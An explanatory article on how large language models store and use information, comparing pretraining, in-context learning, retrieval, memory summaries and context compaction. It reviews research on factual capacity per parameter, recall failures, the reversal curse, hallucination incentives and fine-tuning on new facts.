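# How large language models remember: pretraining, in-context learning, retrieval, memory summaries and context compaction compared

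## Where a language model can hold information

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around one, as are agents that write software or run searches for a user. These products hold information in more than one place, although people often talk as though each had a single memory. An assistant can recall that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia because training stored that fact in the model itself. It can recall that its user is a vegetarian because the user mentioned it in March, and ordinary software saved it in a file and pasted it into the current conversation. The difference matters when a fact is wrong, because a user can edit the file but not the model.

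### What happens in one call

A language model works in calls, each of which takes in text and returns text. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) follows one call from start to finish, using the example of a user who types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?"

Software first joins the question to the rest of the model's input, which includes at least a system prompt, a text from the developer that sets the assistant's role and tone. The software then splits the combined text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token is usually a word or part of one. Common English words tend to take one token each, while the German *Trägheit* (inertia) takes three. Each token has an index number in the model's vocabulary, but the network receives an embedding instead, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the token. Related tokens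 are given similar embeddings.

The embeddings pass through the layers of a neural network, which combine them with the model's weights. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training sets and that determine what a model does. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them, the product of training on more than 15 trillion tokens. What comes out at the far end is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After the question about Darwin's book "Charles" should score high, and so perhaps should "The". The software picks one token, either the most probable or, depending on a setting called temperature, a slightly less probable one. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again. With "Charles" in place, "Darwin" becomes likely. The loop ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. (In practice the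 system keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, in what engineers call the key-value cache, so that it need not compute them afresh on every round.)

This loop doesn't change the model's weights. A prompt can still teach a model, in the sense that a few examples may enable it to do a task it would otherwise have failed at. But as Jurafsky and Martin point out, only the context and the network's temporary activations have changed, so whatever the model learned from the conversation is lost when it ends.

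A language model can follow a chat from one message to the next because software resends the whole conversation each time. If the user follows up with "When did it come out?", the model can work out what "it" refers to only because the earlier question and answer are sent with the new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default and tells them to send the full history with every request. It also says that developers may write the assistant's earlier turns themselves. An invented reply might register as out of character, but the model has no record of its own to check it against.

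Companies do offer to keep the transcript on their servers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also calls each text-generation request independent and stateless, but it can store a conversation and let the developer refer to it by an identifier. It still bills all the earlier tokens as input on each new turn. Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a conversation on its server until five minutes after the last request. In both cases the server stores the conversation, and the model receives the old text as input again with each request.

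### The context window and the harness

The text in a call is its context, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that this limit covers output as well as input. Thinking, the intermediate text many models write before their answer, also counts. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of one million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the rest.

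Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for ordinary users, puts a million tokens at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Few people type that much, but they still run out of room because the system prompt, every tool description, every file the agent opens and every search result take up space in the same window. Caching makes repeated text cheaper but doesn't free any space. Accuracy also tends to fall as the context grows.

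The harness is the software around a model that builds its context, runs its tools and stores its files. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* define the term in much the same way. Because the harness adds text to the context, someone who types a single line may well be sending thousands of tokens. Bolin lists what the Codex harness inserts before the user's first message, in order: a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions from the developer's settings, the user's own instructions gathered from several sources, and the current folder and command shell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file of project instructions, plus the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (whichever comes first) of a notes file that Claude has written in earlier sessions.

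### Two places, five mechanisms

A running model can draw only on its weights and its context. Anthropic's tutorial opens with the same point. Claude Code, for example, saves every message and tool result of a session to a plain file on the user's disk, but a new session starts with none of that history in its context. The file has no effect on any answer until something copies part of it into the context. The same is true of a company's document archive and of the web. Retrieval, memory summaries and compaction are ways of deciding which text enters the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls the whole task context engineering and defines it as curating and maintaining the best set of tokens for the model to work from.

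The rule needs two qualifications. First, *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes research designs, including Titans and TTT-E2E, that adjust some of their parameters while they run, so their weights are not entirely fixed. Second, the context is not always readable text. Bolin explains that when Codex shortens a long session, OpenAI's server returns a list of items to replace the old input, including an encrypted block that carries over the model's internal understanding of the conversation. The block still reaches the model through its input, so it is not a third place to hold information, but users cannot open it to see what was kept.

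The five mechanisms are these:

- Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each error the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Further training of the weights after that is fine-tuning.
- In-context learning is a change in what a model does that comes from text in its context, with the weights unchanged.
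- Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means searching an outside store and placing what the search finds in the context before the model answers.
- A memory summary is a set of notes distilled from past sessions and placed in the context of later ones. A session is one continuous conversation or task.
- Context compaction replaces a session's history with something shorter so that the same session can continue.

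Retrieval, memory summaries and context compaction all depend on in-context learning. A retrieved page or a note from last week affects the answer only because the model can use text it has only just been given. If it handles that text badly, even a perfect search does not help.

Retrieval and memory summaries are easy to confuse because both bring old material into a new conversation. Retrieval returns stored text unchanged, while a memory summary returns a rewritten version, normally produced by a model. If a user once discussed a supplier's contract and now wants its number, a search of the stored contract either finds the page with the number or misses it. A memory note may say only "user is renegotiating a supplier contract", in which case the model can't get the number from the notes even if it sees all of them. In practice the two mechanisms mix, since a system with thousands of notes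 has to search them. Some writers distinguish the two by origin instead. *LLM Agent Memory*, a survey from March 2026, treats RAG as drawing evidence from an outside body of text and agent memory as building up records of the agent's own interactions. The two tests usually agree, but they give different answers for a system that stores raw transcripts of past chats and searches them. Such a system is memory by origin but retrieval by what it returns, and like other retrieval it can miss the relevant passage.

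Memory summaries and compaction are also commonly confused, since a model often writes both and both are shorter than the material they summarise. They differ in where the text goes. In the Anthropic tutorial's example of memory, a user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes it down, and on Thursday the note goes into a fresh conversation ahead of the first message. Compaction happens during a conversation. When the window is nearly full, the application holds back the user's next message, has the model summarise the conversation so far, replaces the history with the summary, and then passes the held message on. The compacted text therefore has to carry the state of unfinished work, such as which bug is still open, most of which a memory note can leave out. An omission during compaction can derail the agent's next step, while an omission from a memory note may not cause trouble until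 a conversation next month.

### Five questions and four test items

The mechanisms differ in where the information sits, when it is written there, how the model reads it, what gets lost, and how someone can correct or delete it. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare memory systems by nearly the same criteria, with persistence and governance as separate headings.

It is hard to tell how information was lost, because different faults can give the user the same wrong answer. If an assistant cannot produce the contract number, perhaps nobody ever stored it, a summary left it out, or a search returned the wrong page. The number may also have been in the context all along, and the model failed to use it. Each fault needs a different repair.

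Information in the weights is harder to correct or delete than information held almost anywhere else. An administrator can remove a record from an outside store and log the deletion, because the record has a specific location that knowledge in the weights lacks. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memory in AI*, describe such knowledge as hard to update selectively, and Han and colleagues rate memory inside the model as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion.

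Researchers do not agree on how to classify these mechanisms. Du and colleagues split memory into parametric (in the weights) and contextual. *LLM Agent Memory* has three kinds: ordinary text, intermediate results such as the key-value cache, and parameters. Jia et al. (2025), in *The AI Hippocampus*, divide memory into implicit, explicit and agentic. The CoALA scheme, which *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) calls a default reference, borrows from psychology and separates working memory, memory of events, memory of facts and memory of skills. Researchers also disagree about what counts as memory. Han and colleagues argue that a long window or a search engine is not memory unless something also decides what to store, update and delete. Zhoubian and colleagues call the word ambiguous and leave out pretrained weights, RAG pipelines and prompt-level notes, so their survey excludes most of the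 mechanisms listed above.

Four concrete cases, set in one imagined office, each test a memory mechanism in a different way.

The contract number may appear only once, it must be exact, and a model can't work out a missing digit by reasoning. A summary that leaves the number out or gets it wrong is useless to someone who needs it, even if the rest is accurate.

When a launch moves from 3 May to 17 May, both dates are on record, and the old one may well appear in more documents than the new one. The model therefore needs to find either the current date or both dates with some sign of which was set later.

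A standing instruction is a user's lasting rule about how to do a task, such as "Delete nothing until I confirm." A search based on the user's questions may never find this rule, because it doesn't answer any question a user would ask. But it must be in the context when an agent is about to delete a file, which could be hours after the user typed it.

The last item is the skill of writing in a private notation that the office uses for its shipments. Newcomers learn it from a dozen worked examples, and no one in the office has ever written down the rules. The note "this office has its own shipping notation" is accurate, but a model that has only this note cannot write in the notation.

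## Pretraining: how facts enter the weights and how many fit

Pretraining starts with a network whose weights are random numbers and a very large body of text, which software cuts into stretches of fixed length. At every position in a stretch, the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, just as it does in ordinary use. During pretraining, the software already has the next token, so it can score the prediction. The score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar" and the name is a single token. If the network gave it a probability of 1%, the loss is about 6.6 bits. At 90%, the loss would be about 0.15 bits.

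The training procedure then calculates, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and by how much. It moves each weight a tiny step in that direction and goes on to the next batch of text.

One training step hardly changes the model, and the next batch, which may be about cricket or tax law, moves the same weights for unrelated reasons and can undo part of the change. A fact becomes recoverable because sentences that state it recur in the training data, and their small updates move the weights in partly the same direction, while updates from unrelated text mostly don't. Training only makes "Ulaanbaatar" a likely continuation of many different phrases about Mongolia's capital, and never stores the fact as a separate entry.

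### Where in the network a fact sits

Nearly all large language models are transformers. These networks alternate between attention layers, in which each token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each vector separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and proposed that they work as a store of keys and values. Leaving out some constants, such a layer computes

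FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector. Each row of the matrix K is a key, and the layer multiplies x by every key to get a score for how well the two match. The function f sets negative scores to zero. Each remaining score scales the corresponding row of V, called a value, and the layer adds up the scaled values. The sum pushes the model's prediction towards some tokens and away from others. (These keys and values are weights, unlike the vectors in the key-value cache.)

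To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. Graduate students read the 25 training passages that scored highest on each key and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next word of the passage that scored highest on its key only about 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance but leaves most values unexplained.

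These are patterns of wording and topic rather than facts like Mongolia's capital. The layer also combines many entries at once. A typical passage activated hundreds of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value in it.

Later researchers nevertheless modelled facts as the property of single neurons, each neuron being one key with its value. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, object that a layer built this way would store too few facts for its size to match real language models. In their account the facts lie on top of one another in the same numbers. The simplest version is a single matrix, which adds up every fact's value multiplied by its key:

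W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Feeding in the first key gives

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) + v₃(k₃·k₁) + …

The first term is the correct answer, and the rest is cross-talk from other facts. Cross-talk stays small while the keys are nearly perpendicular, because dot products such as k₂·k₁ are then close to zero. It grows as the layer stores more facts, and the layer gets a fact wrong once another value outscores the right one.

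Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a feed-forward layer is equivalent to a memory of this kind once its inputs are suitably transformed. They also find that a layer can answer every clean query correctly and still fail inside a transformer, because attention layers deliver slightly noisy queries. To work there, the layer must score the right answer higher than the alternatives by a clear margin. Their experiments used small synthetic models, so they are better evidence of how a transformer can store facts efficiently than of how any commercial model does.

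*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents key-value memory as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer, while Jia et al. list a rival hypothesis that attention matters more for storage. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with no feed-forward layers. Given 1,000 repetitions of each fact, these models stored as much per parameter as ordinary ones. Given only 100, ordinary models stored more than 1.5 times as much. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, although a model without feed-forward layers seems to need more repetition.

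### How many bits fit

Allen-Zhu and Li mainly wanted to measure capacity, which required facts with a known information content, so they invented people. Software picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random and wrote them up as a short biography ("Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996"). Because the details are random, a model can't reliably predict them without memorizing them. A birth date, drawn from 67,200 possibilities, carries about 16 bits, and a whole biography carries about 48, not counting the name. After training, the researchers measured the model's remaining loss on the names and details alone and used it to calculate how many bits the model must have stored.

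Models from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Reaching that level took 1,000 exposures to each fact; with 100, capacity fell to about 1 bit. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in training, in any wording, so a single pass through the web may expose a model to a famous fact a million times.

Competing text greatly reduced how many rare facts a model could store. In one test, seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk biographies of other people, which the model could not learn properly. The junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when it saw each fact 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when it saw each fact 1,000 times. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold.

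Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random tokens instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits and there was nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. As the dataset grew, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

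The two figures differ partly because the studies count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li exclude the capacity a model uses for the sentences around the facts, whereas the study of random sequences counts every token. Both studies estimate capacity at a few bits per parameter, so total capacity grows in proportion to model size.

### The Purdue study

In October 2026 a group at Purdue University reported something that looked much better. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random triples of the form (Paris, capital_of, France). For each number of facts they searched for the narrowest model that could get every triple right, where width means the length of the vector that stands for a token. A set of 45 facts needed an average width of 3.3, and 49,920 facts needed only 19. The best-fitting curve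 was logarithmic:

width = 2.756 × ln(number of facts + 80.6) − 10.09

Statistical tests rejected both a linear and a power-law fit. The group suggests that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier measurements implied.

That conclusion depends on which parameters one counts. In the largest experiment, each fact identifies one of 16,640 entities, which takes about 14 bits, so the whole set contains roughly 700,000 bits. The attention and feed-forward layers of the smallest successful model have 4,617 parameters. If those layers stored all the facts, each parameter would have to hold about 152 bits, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold.

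The rest of the model is its embedding table, which has one row for every entity and relation. With 16,643 rows of 19 numbers each, the table holds 99% of the parameters. The layers stay small because the table grows with the data. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, with signs of levelling off. This is about what Allen-Zhu and Li found with a different design.

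A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The group kept the number of facts at 9,216 and shrank the vocabulary 48-fold, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The required width rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, this works out to about 2.2 bits per parameter for the first model and about 1.8 for the second, so the layers had to grow to make up for the smaller embedding table.

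Commercial models have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several tokens, so they can't add a row for each new person. Basareh and colleagues say they did not test whether the logarithmic law holds with a table of fixed size. Until someone does, the law is a result about width in models whose vocabulary grows with the data, and a poor guide to how many facts a chatbot can store.

The study shows how much capacity measurements depend on training. The researchers showed their models each fact up to 40,000 times and searched extensively for good training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew far faster, roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75.

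### What survives the compression

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, like one in Meta's Llama 3 family. At 2 bits per parameter it can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits it would be 3.6 gigabytes. A token of English averages about four bytes, which puts the training text at roughly 60 terabytes, or 30,000 times the lower figure. (Morris and colleagues put this amount of text at about 7 terabytes. That is only half a byte per token, which would make sense only for heavily compressed text, and it is still 3,500 times too much.)

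So most of the text cannot be stored word for word in the weights. Morris and colleagues observed this in models trained on web pages with duplicates removed. When the dataset was small, the models memorised individual passages. Once it exceeded their capacity, they retained less about each passage and became better at predicting unseen text. With enough data, they completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so their successes came from general language ability. These results do not cover text that is copied many times, such as a software licence, because the duplicates had been removed.

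Facts take up far less space than the text that states them. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters could store that much if every fact appeared often enough in its training data.

Facts that fit a pattern take even less capacity to store. If "sibling of" always works in both directions, half the facts about siblings follow from the other half. Basareh and colleagues found that their models needed less width for data with such structure. A skill is the extreme case, because one procedure for addition covers sums that the model has never seen.

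In released models, better training has also improved reasoning without measurably increasing the number of obscure facts that a model of a given size holds. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions, from the well known to the very obscure. (This is Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.) Among 100 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, those from 2026 answered no more questions than models of the same size from 2023. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month at constant size.

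Whether a model learns a fact seems to depend on how often text states it, rather than on how famous its subject is. For the most prominent institutions and places in Li's set, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47%. Articles about a famous bridge all give its name, but few give the year it opened. Li did not count mentions in any training set, so this explanation relies on stand-ins such as page views and citations. Among computer scientists with fewer than 50 citations, no more than 15% of the models recognized any one person.

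### Estimating the size of closed models

Li's main purpose was to estimate the parameter counts of leading models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish. If obscure facts take up parameters and clever training can't compress them, the number of such facts a model can recall gives some indication of its size.

The method sorts questions into seven tiers of difficulty using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it and the third does not. Li then plotted the scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, against the logarithm of their size. The scores fall close to a straight line, rising about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. A closed model's size can be estimated by finding where its score falls on that line. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI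 model from earlier in 2026, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The first version of the paper gave a single estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found two serious problems. The code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper, which inflated small models' scores, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, though they said nobody should trust that number either. In a reply under their post, Li accepted the criticism, wrote that it would not be honest to give a single figure given the spread, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

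The revised version removes the penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 faulty questions and reports ranges. It still has only two models above a trillion parameters to calibrate against, so the largest estimates are extrapolations. It also counts a refusal to answer as not knowing the answer. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus line falls from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the later model declining to answer more often. The method is therefore a weak way to estimate the size of a particular closed model. The finding that factual recall has not improved at constant model size is better supported, since it held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran.

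### The training cutoff

Developers have to stop collecting text before training ends. The date they stop is the model's training cutoff, and nothing written later can affect the weights unless the developer trains the model further. Li describes asking successive models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, several models could name challenges from multiple years. These models come from different companies and differ in more than their dates, but the example fairly illustrates how models learn public facts in batches, often long after the event.

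The cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests. An event from the month before it may appear in only a few articles, while people have written about older events for years. In Li's data, models knew less about institutions and places founded since 2000 than about those founded between 1900 and 1950.

The imagined office's ten-digit contract number carries about 33 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter it would take up about 17 of a model's billions of parameters. But a private contract is unlikely to be in the training text, and it can't be if it dates from after the cutoff. Even if a later training run included the contract, the number would probably appear only once among trillions of tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned facts poorly even after 100 exposures when the training data also contained junk. And a model may fail to produce a fact when a user asks for it, even if the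 fact is stored in its weights.

Suppose the launch date was public news and the office moved it yesterday. Every article from before the cutoff gives the old date, so training has made the model more likely to produce it, and nothing in the weights marks it as outdated. The developer could fine-tune the model on the correction, but few would do so for one office's calendar. Without that fine-tuning, the assistant can give the new date only if its context includes it.

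## Recalling facts from the weights, and revising them

If a model reads the start of an article about Oasis that breaks off just before the name of the club where the band first played, it may well continue with "the Boardwalk". But when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the same model may name some other group. An ordinary quiz marks that answer wrong without showing whether the fact was missing from the model or stored but not recalled. Adding a missing fact requires more training text or a bigger model, while a better question may be enough to recall a stored one.

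### Encoding and recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion built a test called WikiProfile to try to tell the two apart (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026). It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, each linking a subject to an object that comes later in the text. One links the Scottish band Love and Money to its bassist, Bobby Paterson.

Every fact has ten questions. Two test encoding by giving the model the article's text up to just before the object and having it either continue the sentence or answer a question about it. Four test recall without the article. Two of these are direct (who was the bassist?) and two are reverse (which band did Bobby Paterson form with three others?), with one bookish and one conversational wording in each pair. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

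Each model answered each question eight times. The grade g(q) is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong, and the definitions follow from it:

- A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on all four recall questions.

In this study, recall means knowing a fact that the model encodes. The researchers turned thinking off for the encoding questions, because a model that reasons might work out an answer it doesn't encode. They ran the recall questions both with and without thinking.

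The encoding test measures the model's behaviour without inspecting its weights. A success shows that the model can produce the right name after reading about a hundred words of the original article. This could occasionally be a good guess, although the group filtered out facts that seemed easy to guess. A failure is weaker evidence, since another prompt might have elicited the fact. The definitions also make some gap between encoding and knowing almost inevitable, because a fact counts as encoded after one success in two, but as known only if the model answers all four recall questions correctly.

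### What 13 models could and could not recall

The table shows six of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Gemma is Google's open-weight family. The last column counts facts that the model knows either with thinking or without it.

| Model | Encodes | Knows without thinking | Knows with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
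| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode nearly all the facts in the set, but without thinking they fail to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively, even though they encode them. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that they encode but can't recall without it, compared with at most about 20% of the facts that failed the encoding test.

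It's a little odd that thinking helps at all, since naming a bassist takes no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues prefer a simple explanation, that the intermediate text puts related words in front of the model, as the article did in the encoding test. Their data fit this better than the idea that models deduce the answer from other facts, but don't rule out deduction. More varied answers would also make one of the eight more likely to be right by luck, but that can't explain the results for models trained to think, because their answers became more consistent. Gemma models, which had no such training and merely followed a prompt to reason step by step, became less consistent.

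Larger models improve mostly by encoding more facts. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts that failed the encoding test and stayed unknown fell from 85% to 23%. The share that the model encoded but could not recall even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%. Gemini 3 Pro encoded most rare facts but had more trouble recalling them. It encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those it encoded. For the least-visited fifth, the figures were 94.5% and 63.3%. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

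The near-perfect encoding scores apply to Wikipedia, which developers train on heavily and many other websites copy, so they don't show that leading models have stored most of what is on the web. Models may never have stored facts about people as obscure as the little-cited computer scientists in Li's probes.

### The reversal curse

Many of the recall failures occur in only one direction. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. This is a mild case of the reversal curse, where a model trained on "A is B" may fail to answer "Who is B?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues named it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In their best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When asked for the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded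 for 33%. It had ten attempts at each question.

GPT-4's training text is secret, so the group also ran a controlled test on invented people. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences like "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 rewordings of each fact that all kept the same order. When a question gave the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time. When it gave the name, the model produced the right description 0.1% of the time. For facts that the training text stated name first, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one when it saw the description. (If the sentence is in the context, models can reverse it perfectly well.)

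An obvious reason is that next-token training on the Hawthorne sentence rewards the model for predicting the name after the description, and no sentence in the training set rewards the opposite prediction. A simple matrix memory W = v₁k₁ᵀ has the same asymmetry, since feeding in the key k₁ returns the value v₁, but feeding in v₁ doesn't return k₁. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) came to the same conclusion using controlled data. Its models had learned that two relations were inverses of each other but still failed because of word order. Training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly equal.

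In WikiProfile's multiple-choice tests, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without the link from bassist to band couldn't pick the band from a list. They infer that the model stores the association in both directions but fails to recall it.

Experiments in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) suggest that a model trained to recall a fact in both directions stores it as two separate entries rather than one. The training methods hid some words of a sentence and made the model restore them, so it sometimes had to predict the first name from the second. On facts about invented celebrities, this raised reverse accuracy from about zero to 45% in a small Gemma model. Accuracy stayed at zero when the training never hid the first name. The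 model's vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell such a pair from two unrelated facts.

Multiple choice may also be an easier test than it seems. When "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can go from band to bassist, the direction it learned, and check that the name matches. Choosing the right answer therefore doesn't prove that the model also learned the link from bassist to band. The gap in WikiProfile is only nine points, probably because much of the web states these facts in both orders.

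### Why a failed recall becomes a false answer

When recall fails, the network still gives every token a probability. If a question asks for the name of a band, the likely tokens are names of bands, so a wrong answer looks like a right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

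The group, mostly at OpenAI, explains such answers in two steps. Pretraining comes first. Imagine a quiz that mixes true statements with random plausible errors, half and half. Any language model can take this quiz if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (share of the quiz it gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

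where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates. Pretraining tends to make δ small too. That leaves the quiz, and a model can't sort right birthdays from wrong ones if the training text never gave them.

The group estimated how often that happens using an idea from Alan Turing, that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Capital cities appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. The theorem assumes that facts follow no pattern, which is truer of birthdays and contract numbers than of most knowledge.

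Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the second step of the argument is that grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than "I don't know" earns. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

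They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing at 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way to reduce false answers in four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. All four gave fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the method. The experiment shows that accuracy rankings create an incentive to guess, but not how far false answers would fall under better grading.

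WikiProfile adds a source of false answers that the birthday theorem leaves out, namely facts that the model encodes but can't recall. More thinking or a different question may help the model recall these facts, but neither will help with a fact that the training text never contained, unless the answer follows from something else the model knows.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

A developer can add a new fact to the weights after pretraining only by training the model further, which can damage what the weights already store. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They tested Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, on trivia questions under many different prompts, and kept only the questions it always or never answered correctly. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 questions of each kind and held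 back other questions it had always answered correctly, to test its recall of old facts.

The model learned about 95% of the new facts. Its accuracy on the held-back questions peaked at 93%, once it had picked up the question format, and then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy ended at 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as updating the whole model. Updating only the attention layers preserved old knowledge (93%), but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

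A lack of capacity does not seem to explain the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about entities whose names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and about entities with codes like "Loc_fcfb42". Learning about the named entities caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while learning about the coded ones caused almost none, even at a million new facts. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Cross-talk would produce this result if similar names have similar keys.

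Self-distillation prevented most of the loss of old facts. The researchers saved a copy of the model after a short round of training on known facts, then penalised the model when its output probabilities drifted from the copy's. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as it did with ordinary fine-tuning (within 1.5 percentage points), and its accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

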